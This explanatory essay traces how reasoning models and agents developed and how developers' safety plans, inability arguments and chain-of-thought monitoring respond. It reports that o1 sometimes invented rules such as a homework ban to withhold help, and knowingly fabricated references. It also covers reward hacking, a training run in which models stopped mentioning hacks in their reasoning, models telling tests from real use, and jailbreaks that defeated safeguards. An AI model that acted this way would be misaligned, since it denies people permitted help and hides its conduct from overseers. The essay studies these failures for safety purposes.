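# Reasoning models, AI agents and safety planning under fast capability change

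## From chat models to agents, and what a safety plan contains

Since 2023 the leading AI systems have become more capable and have also changed in how they work. The chat models of that year answered questions immediately. Developers have since trained language models to write out intermediate steps before answering (reasoning models) and connected them to tools that let them act on a computer (agents). Over the same period, developers wrote safety plans that set out what to test before a release, which results call for stronger protection, and when to hold a model back. Several times between 2024 and 2026, models improved faster than the plans allowed for.

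### How developers made a chat model

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the usual point of comparison. Its training began with pretraining, in which developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in enormous quantities of text. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token a little more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and some ability to program because they help it predict text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

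A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions helpfully, so OpenAI trained GPT-4 further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge sample answers, and training uses their judgements as a reward signal to make the better-judged behaviour more likely. This changed the model's behaviour more than its knowledge. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this tuning. Much of the safety work also happened at this stage. OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to attack the model, turned some of their findings into training data, and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer disallowed requests, though users could still get round the refusals with carefully written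 prompts.

GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. It solved 67% of the short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. On Leetcode, a programming practice site, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems and 3 of 45 hard ones. It invented facts, did not learn from experience and, in OpenAI's description, could be confidently wrong without "taking care to double-check work". Failing to check work is a serious weakness on hard programming problems, because one early mistake spoils everything built on it.

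OpenAI could forecast some of this. Its researchers fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to smaller models, where L is the model's prediction error, C is the computation spent on training, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from runs that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the computation. This was encouraging for planning, but C includes only training computation, and Bengio and colleagues observe that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from computation at the time of use.

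### Reasoning and the agent loop

People had been prompting models to show their working, or chain of thought, since early 2022. In September 2024, as Gleave (2025) recounts in *AI in 2025*, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model with extensive training to do this, mainly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Producing a chain of thought uses extra inference compute, so each answer takes longer and costs more. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave reasons for its answer. A reasoning model checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against each line and chose the coffee bean.

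Agents needed additional software around the model, known as scaffolding. The scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model still produces only text, so it writes an instruction for one of the tools, for example to open a file, and the scaffolding carries out the instruction and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next instruction, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the cycle reaches a limit.

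One software bug shows the difference. Suppose a hotel-booking site charges some guests for an extra night. The program measures each stay in hours, from midnight to midnight, divides by 24 and rounds up. On the weekend when the clocks go back, a two-night stay in London lasts 49 hours, so the program rounds it up to three nights and overcharges the guest.

A programmer pastes the faulty lines into a chat model and describes the complaint. The model may well reply immediately that the program should round down. This fixes the autumn bookings, but when a two-night stay in spring lasts 47 hours, the site will charge for only one night.

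A reasoning model, given the same lines, writes out some cases first. It tries rounding down, finds that this gives one night for the spring weekend, and rejects the idea. It then recommends counting calendar dates and ignoring hours. That principle is right, but the fix may still fail because the programmer pasted only a few lines of the program.

An agent can work on the whole program. It finds the calculation, changes it to count dates, writes a test for the autumn weekend and runs it. The test fails because the code still returns three nights. The agent checks how the site stores times and finds that it uses universal time, in which midnight in a London summer is 23:00 on the previous day, so the stay seems to begin one date early. The agent adds a conversion to local time and runs the tests again, and they pass. If it has permission, it can also put the new version live.

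The failed test was important there because it let the agent notice and correct its mistake. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in agents' abilities mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Recovery matters because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, but never recovers from an error, finishes a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. Agents improved quickly on shorter repairs. Gleave notes that on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the early coding agent Devin solved around 14% of tasks in March 2024, and the best models reached 74% in November 2025.

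The last step, putting the new version live, matters most for safety. With a chat model, a person must act on a suggestion before it has any effect. Agents "can act, with direct effects on their environment" (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026), and people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage.

By December 2026 leading agents can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week. This estimate is based on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that METR predicts the agent will complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*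 (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that places OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at this level, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents also perform worse on everyday work than on benchmarks, by a wide margin if Naam (2026) is right in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own internal work.

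### The parts of a safety plan

A developer first published a safety plan of the modern type in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such plans as of December 2025. The details differ a good deal, but most of the plans follow the same order.

A plan starts from a **threat model**, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. It describes an attacker, what the attacker lacks, and which of those things a model might supply. The most common threats in the twelve plans are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make every other capability arrive sooner.

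The next component is the **dangerous-capability evaluation**. For biological weapons, the cheapest version is a quiz on laboratory problems. An uplift trial tests more directly whether a model helps people do the work. It gives some novices the model and others only the internet, then compares how far each group gets through a relevant procedure. A poor prompt or a missing tool can hide an ability and make a model look weaker than it is. Seven of the twelve plans express an intention to draw out a model's full capability.

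The developer then compares the results with a **capability threshold**. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Anthropic's comparable threshold is significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Because "meaningful" and "significant" are not numerical, someone at each company has to decide which test results meet the threshold. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks. A fixed score is easier to apply, but it doesn't show whether anybody could build a weapon with the model's help.

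If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must have stronger **safeguards** in place. People in the field call this an if-then commitment. Some safeguards protect the weights from theft, since a thief can remove the other protections. The rest limit what users can get from the model, through filters, trained refusals or access restrictions.

The **release decision** comes next. Nine of the twelve plans contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. The development conditions also cover models that a company uses internally before release or never releases, which the deployment conditions can miss. At its "High" level, OpenAI's plan requires security controls during development but leaves the fuller safeguards until deployment. It requires those safeguards during development only at "Critical", its highest level.

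The last stage is **monitoring after release**, in which the developer watches for misuse, repeats its tests and repairs safeguards that break. Gleave reports that his organisation, FAR.AI, found prompts that defeated the protections of both Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 within a week or two of testing. This stage offers much less protection for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's files and the developer cannot recall them.

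Most of these commitments began as voluntary, but some are starting to become legal requirements. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a plan that includes thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that there is always a next tier to monitor.

### The inability argument

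For the first couple of years most release decisions leaned on a simple claim, that the model was not capable enough to cause the harm in question. This is the inability argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked it out for cyberattacks. They start from models of the risk, derive proxy tasks that can stand in for parts of an attack, specify how to test them, and tie the results back to the claim of safety. Stripped down, an argument of this type runs as follows:

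1. To cause the harm, an attacker would need the model to do task T.
2. Any model that could do T could also do the easier proxy task P.
3. This model, properly tested, cannot do P.
4. So an attacker cannot use this model to cause the harm in this way.

The attraction of this argument is that if a model has no dangerous capabilities, nobody has to trust its safeguards or its good behaviour. The argument depends mainly on premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 fails if a model can do the dangerous task by a route that the proxy misses. Premise 3 describes a model in a particular set-up, and better scaffolding or more inference compute can turn a failure into a pass without any change to the weights. A newer worry is that a poor score may reflect how a model behaves under test and hide what it can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

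Even a sound inability argument covers only one model at one time. When a later model passes P, premise 3 no longer holds. The developer then has no argument, and must find either a harder proxy or a different kind of reason to believe that release is safe. Passing P does not establish that the model is dangerous, since P is easier than T.

Proxy tests quickly stop being useful as models improve. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from early 2025, describes LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks released in July 2024. By September, o1-preview scored 75% at fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops safety tests, predicted that inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing serious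 harm, "will fail over the next year".

He was about right for biology. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 had given non-experts no statistically significant help with a weapons-relevant procedure. Gleave reports that by the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled how far they could get compared with using the internet alone. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models that year with additional safeguards because testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. This finding does not prove danger, but the inability argument holds only if the possibility of such help is ruled out.

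*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had anticipated the change. Once models cross dangerous-capability thresholds, a developer must argue that nobody will be able to use those capabilities to cause unacceptable harm. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the new claim is that the AI cannot do dangerous things "given we're looking at it super hard". This is harder to establish because the safeguards now need testing against people trying to beat them. In a control evaluation, for instance, testers assume that the model is working against its safety measures, devise ways for it to get around them and check whether any succeed. Chan said the field was "not at all" ready to rely on tests of this kind.

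These steps all take time, because someone has to recruit volunteers for an uplift trial, build a filter and then attack it, and approve a new threshold. Forecasts can help planners start earlier, but they have tended to underestimate progress. In January 2026, when the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within two months, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. The International AI Safety Report had a similar problem with its 2025 edition and began to publish updates between editions. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, says the updates were needed because no annual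 report could keep up. A safety plan involves more work than a report, and much of that work has to happen in sequence, so capability could outpace it too.

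## OpenAI o1: training a model to reason before it answers

OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model that large numbers of people used. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki recalls that OpenAI first gained confidence in the approach behind it in mid-2023, months after GPT-4 came out, through a project called RLSlow. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, and published test results for it and the stronger o1, which followed in December.

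### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) briefly describes how a reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. During training, the model became better at correcting its own mistakes and breaking hard steps into easier ones, and it learned to try another approach when the first wasn't working. OpenAI called the process highly data-efficient and noted that the limits on scaling it differ substantially from those on pretraining.

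OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the amount of computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method four months later. OpenAI also showed users a summary instead of the raw chains of thought, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble. A chain of thought is useful for monitoring only if the model writes what it would have written anyway, so OpenAI chose not to train the chain of thought to be polite or to follow company policy. The resulting text may contain things that a company would rather not show its customers.

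Hiding the reasoning also kept it from outside testers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had to examine o1 without seeing its chain of thought, so it relied on short summaries that it prompted the model to give.

### Two curves and a mathematics contest

The most important evidence in the September post is a pair of graphs of accuracy on the AIME, a 15-problem contest for the top mathematics students in American high schools. One graph shows accuracy rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows it rising with inference compute, the time the finished model takes on each problem.

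Both graphs plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute. If going from 1 unit to 10 adds ten percentage points, the next ten points require going from 10 units to 100. Even so, the second curve gave planners another input to consider. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's error from training compute alone, but o1's performance also depended on how much compute it used to answer, which somebody chooses after training.

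OpenAI reported the following AIME scores for the two new models and for GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time.

| How the answer was chosen | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Most common answer among 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Highest-scored of 1,000 attempts | not reported | not reported | 93% |

The post's main text gives GPT-4o a score of 12%, which falls between its two entries in the table. o1's score is much higher than any of these figures. The gap in the top row reflects both training and inference compute. Each model had one attempt, but o1 wrote a long chain of thought in that attempt, and OpenAI generally ran it at the highest inference setting.

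o1 also did much better than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It scored 77.3% on single attempts, against 50.6% for GPT-4o, and beat the PhD experts OpenAI had recruited for comparison. However, people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some ordinary writing tasks.

### Longer reasoning, votes and checkers

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer. The model can then test an idea, find that it fails and go back, as the reasoning model did with the hotel bookings.

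Another way is to run the model many times on the same problem and take the most common answer. Suppose the right answer to a contest problem is 204. On each attempt, the model has a 40% chance of reaching 204 and a 25% chance of making a particular slip that leads to 240. Otherwise it gives one of many scattered wrong answers. In 64 independent attempts, 204 appears about 26 times on average and 240 about 16 times. The most common answer is 204 about 93% of the time, whereas a single attempt is right only 40% of the time.

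If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the slip is more common than the right answer, a single attempt is right 25% of the time and the vote only about 7%. Voting favors whichever answer the model gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. This may be why it helped o1 a good deal on the AIME but hardly at all on GPQA Diamond, where 64 attempts raised the score from 77.3% to 78.0%. On the biology questions, the vote did slightly worse than a single attempt.

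A checker can pick out a correct answer that is too rare among the attempts to win a vote. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1000, which is more than 99.99%. The difficulty is recognising a correct attempt. For the 93% score on the AIME, OpenAI ranked the attempts with a learned scoring function, which can be wrong. Programs are easier to check because one can run them.

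OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It competed under the contestants' rules, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many candidate programs and used tests and a scoring function to choose which to submit. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing submissions at random would have given 156 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 without any selection strategy, above the threshold for a gold medal.

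The same weights performed like a middling contestant or a gold medallist, depending on the number of tries. No human contestant gets 10,000 submissions, so the higher score is not a fair comparison with people. It is more relevant to security, because an attacker trying to break into a program can often check each attempt by seeing whether it works.

Later models have gone much further. Raschka (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of logic puzzles and generalisation. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

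### Capability depends on the budget

If performance rises with inference compute, a model with fixed weights does not have a single capability level. A claim that the model cannot do a task is therefore incomplete unless the tester also states how long the model could reason, how many attempts it had, which tools it could use and how the final answer was chosen from its attempts.

In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reports testing o1's hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts at each challenge and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, o1 completed 46% of the high-school challenges and 13% of the professional-level ones. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low.

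A model's failure to solve a challenge in 12 attempts is weak evidence that it would fail in many more. If a model solves a challenge once in a hundred tries, all 12 attempts will fail about 89% of the time, and the testers will record the challenge as unsolved. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly solve it. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which may overstate an attacker's chances, since a model that misses a key insight may miss it every time.

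OpenAI acknowledged the problem in the card, describing its dangerous-capability evaluations as a lower bound on risk and listing "longer rollouts" (longer runs of the model) among the things that could bring out more ability. This is a sensible caveat, but an inability argument needs an upper bound, a level of ability that no attacker with a realistic budget could exceed.

OpenAI's safety plan at the time allowed it to deploy only models rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. Its Safety Advisory Group rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Those ratings may well have been right, but they depended on a judgement about how much ability the tests had missed.

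METR's tests suggest that an evaluation can miss a large part of a model's capability. With simple scaffolding, an earlier checkpoint of o1 seemed to do worse on METR's agent tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already on the market. METR then adapted the scaffolding, partly by generating six options at each step and selecting among them. With these changes, o1 overtook Claude and performed about as well as people who had two hours per task. METR estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model used the tools incorrectly. The forum post *OpenAI o1* quotes METR's statement that, when it tested the earlier models in September, it "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities of the models".

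It was also somewhat unclear which model the December card described. METR had used an earlier checkpoint, and OpenAI had run its own dangerous-capability tests on a near-final version. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a critical post from that month, objects that the card's tests largely weren't run on the model OpenAI released. Results from a weaker version give only weak support to an inability argument about the released model.

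Testers can reduce the problem by running the same test at several inference budgets and extending the curve to what an attacker could afford. They would have to repeat the tests as inference gets cheaper. A curve that is smooth on a mathematics contest may not be smooth in hacking or biology, so the result would be a forecast with a margin of error. A single score has the same uncertainty but doesn't show it. Laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate have a related gap, because they don't count the compute a model uses at inference.

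Reasoning also improved some safeguards. OpenAI trained the o1 models to reason about its safety rules before responding, and on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of known techniques for getting round refusals, the safety score rose from 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.84 for o1-preview. When OpenAI invited outsiders to attack o1, however, about 6% of their attempts to obtain harmful text succeeded, compared with 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the difference to o1 giving longer, more detailed answers once an attacker had got past a refusal.

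### Written reasoning as a safeguard

o1 also affected safety planning by giving overseers a chain of thought to read, mostly in ordinary language. Before o1, a model's intermediate work existed only as activations, large blocks of numbers from which researchers could extract simple concepts.

OpenAI tested a simple monitor by prompting GPT-4o to look for deception in o1-preview's reasoning and answers to about 100,000 artificial prompts. The monitor flagged 180 responses, or 0.17%. In about half of these, the model invented a policy, such as a ban on helping with homework, and withheld information because of it. In another 43, the model made something up and its reasoning indicated that it knew, usually when a user wanted references that it could not look up. Someone reading only the answers could have found the false references, but not the evidence that the model knew. The monitor had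 been 92% accurate on a small set of labelled examples, but this does not show how many deceptive responses it missed among the 100,000.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, set out the general argument for this kind of monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They begin with how reasoning models learn. Training rewards ordinary answers for looking helpful and harmless. But o1-style training mainly rewards the final result, so the chain of thought may contain things the model would not put in an answer. For example, models that cheat on a task have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

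The paper's stronger claim is that a model has to write down its reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers, with information passing only from earlier layers to later ones. To feed a later layer's result back into an earlier layer, the model must write it out as a token and read it back in. A long enough series of steps that depend on one another therefore has to go through the text. If serious harms such as sabotage need long planning, some of that planning should be visible. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, even though they don't need to, and a monitor can catch some misbehaviour there, but less reliably.

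Korbak and colleagues caution that although some of the reasoning must appear in the text, the incriminating part might not, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all. A model that knows about the monitor might also learn to disguise what it writes. They therefore recommend monitoring as an additional safeguard and warn against treating a clean chain of thought as strong evidence of safety.

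They also list ways in which developers could lose the benefit:

- Much more reinforcement learning might cause the text to drift away from readable English.
- Developers might reward or penalise the reasoning directly, for instance to make it shorter or more polite.
- Pressure on the final answers might spill over, because the same weights produce both.
- New architectures might let models reason at length without writing anything.

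### Google's training accident

In October 2026 Google published an example of direct pressure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the trainers did not intend, perhaps with code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

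Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while the frequency of hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. Anyone who relied on those terms would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating much less. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

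A model can learn to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning without any intention to hide them. Penalizing reasoning that mentions a shortcut makes such reasoning rarer, but the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut, as the trainers want, or by using it without mentioning it.

Google had some evidence that the penalty made the model mention its hacking less, since mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning. The comparison doesn't establish that the penalty also caused the extra hacking, which can increase during training for other reasons. The penalised run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, so monitoring retained some value. But the case shows that a company can damage this safeguard accidentally.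 Google's policy, like OpenAI's in 2024, is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental leakage of the reasoning into grading among the field's current concerns.

Some of the damage may be reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that carries information about its output. For each output, they compare its probability given the chain of thought that produced it with its average probability across several chains for the same prompt. If the two are equal, the chain adds no information about the output and earns no reward. They tried this on a small model that they had trained to hide failed solutions from a monitor. The new training raised the share of hacks the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, though it still missed most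 of them. False alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%.

Shortening a model's reasoning to save compute can also make it less useful to a monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that a language model rate each chain of thought for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Anwar and colleagues used a combined score of this type, out of 4, on an open-weight model they had trained to reason more briefly. On GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Their method recovered a little over half of the loss and kept about 80% of the reduction in length.

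A change of architecture would be harder to repair. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a technique behind GPT-6 Astra's improved performance also means that the model will reveal less of its thinking. The reported technique, recurrent depth, sends information through the same layers several times before the model writes its next token. A model built in this way can take more steps without writing them down, which weakens the claim that long reasoning must appear in the text. Raschka treats the architecture as a rumour and questions whether it has anything to do with hidden reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist says that the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

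Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to test for monitorability and publish the results in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on the subject, which includes tests of whether the model can control its chain of thought or evade a monitor, and an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Cheng observes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist.

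## DeepSeek-R1: a published method and how fast it spread

In January 2025, four months after o1-preview appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched o1 on contest mathematics. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek explained how it had trained its model, and it put the weights online for anyone to download. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature*, gives the algorithm, the rewards and most of the settings.

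### Training R1-Zero by trial and error

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Developers usually fine-tune a model like this on worked answers before reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek skipped that step for an experimental model, R1-Zero, because its researchers suspected that human examples would limit the strategies the model could find.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, using a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning before its answer. A program then compared the answer with the known solution, or ran the code on a set of tests. This is a verifiable reward, since no person or model has to judge the work. Answers that put the reasoning between two markers earned a second reward of equal weight. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score. DeepSeek avoided neural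 networks as judges because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. OpenAI had also used the 2024 AIME to test o1.

R1-Zero's answers also grew steadily longer during training, and words such as "mistake", "however" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became frequent after about step 8,000. DeepSeek did not directly reward self-checking. Training reinforced whatever led to correct answers, and answers in which the model caught an error were presumably correct more often. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and accuracy jumped at that point, so the extra room may explain some of the late change.

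### Group relative policy optimization

A reward means little without something to compare it with. A correct answer is a good reason to change the model if it nearly always fails the problem, but hardly a reason if the problem is easy. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, compares the reward with a prediction made from a partly written answer by a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. This takes a lot of computation and works poorly for long reasoning, because the model may later reverse what it has written.

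In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, the comparison comes from the model's other answers to the same problem. The model writes a group of answers, and each gets a reward r. The advantage of answer i is then

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The next update makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. A correct answer's advantage would have been 2.65 if it were the only correct one, and 0.38 if seven were correct.

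If all eight answers are wrong, as they will be when the model never solves the problem, their scores all equal the mean and the group provides no signal about correctness. DeepSeek used groups of 16, so when a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 15% of groups will contain a correct answer.

GRPO also limits the size of each update. Let ρ be an answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. Training maximises min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where the clip function keeps ρ within ε of 1. Once ρ has moved that far in the desired direction, moving it further does not increase this objective. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

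### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, and the model did badly on ordinary requests. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages. The table gives accuracy on the AIME and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general writing and question answering.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 24.7% |
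| R1 after fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After RL on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| After RL on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

For the first stage, DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero and had people and another model rewrite them in a conversational style. For the third stage, DeepSeek sampled several answers per problem from the stage-two model and kept the correct ones, which produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation.

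Helpfulness can't be checked against a correct answer, so in the last stage of training DeepSeek had to use a neural network to score responses to general requests. It did so for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. In longer runs the model learned to exploit the scorer, and its reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell.

DeepSeek also applied rewards directly to R1's chain of thought, which OpenAI had chosen not to do with o1. It rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language, and its safety reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer. Both choices make the reasoning more pleasant to read, but the safety reward could also make it less useful to a monitor, as the accidental penalty in Google's training run seems to have done.

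### The cost, and six smaller copies

Guo and colleagues put the training cost at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounts for about two-thirds of it. The figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments on a smaller model, and the pretraining of V3-Base, the model R1 was built on. It is a fair estimate of what the additional training cost a company that already had a strong base model and a working method.

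Developers could copy the result with even less work through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on its 800,000 examples and released the resulting models too. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1. The students needed only the teacher's text, without any reinforcement learning of their own. According to DeepSeek, they reasoned better than the ordinary chat versions of the same models.

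### Does reinforcement learning create ability?

R1-Zero's fivefold gain on the AIME has two possible explanations. Training may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or V3-Base may already have been able to solve most of the problems occasionally, and training made it do so regularly.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after RL. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The RL-trained models scored much higher on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about nine percentage points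 at 128 attempts.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves one problem on 5% of attempts and another on 2%, and training raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

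In mathematics, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, so lucky guesses could have produced the same pattern. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. In one benchmark, 24 of 25 problems that the base model rarely solved had at least one sound derivation. They also found the pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by luck.

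DeepSeek's own account is close to this view. DeepSeek says in its paper that V3-Base had seen a great deal of mathematics and code in pretraining, so it could already produce plausible candidate solutions for RL to select from. GRPO also fits this view, because if the model never solves a problem, there is no correct answer to reinforce.

That argument applies to one way of choosing problems. If a model first learns to solve easier versions, its success rate on a hard problem may rise above zero, which gives the algorithm successes to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. The 2025 experiments were also small by the standards of leading developers. The main ones used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more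 RL would change the result.

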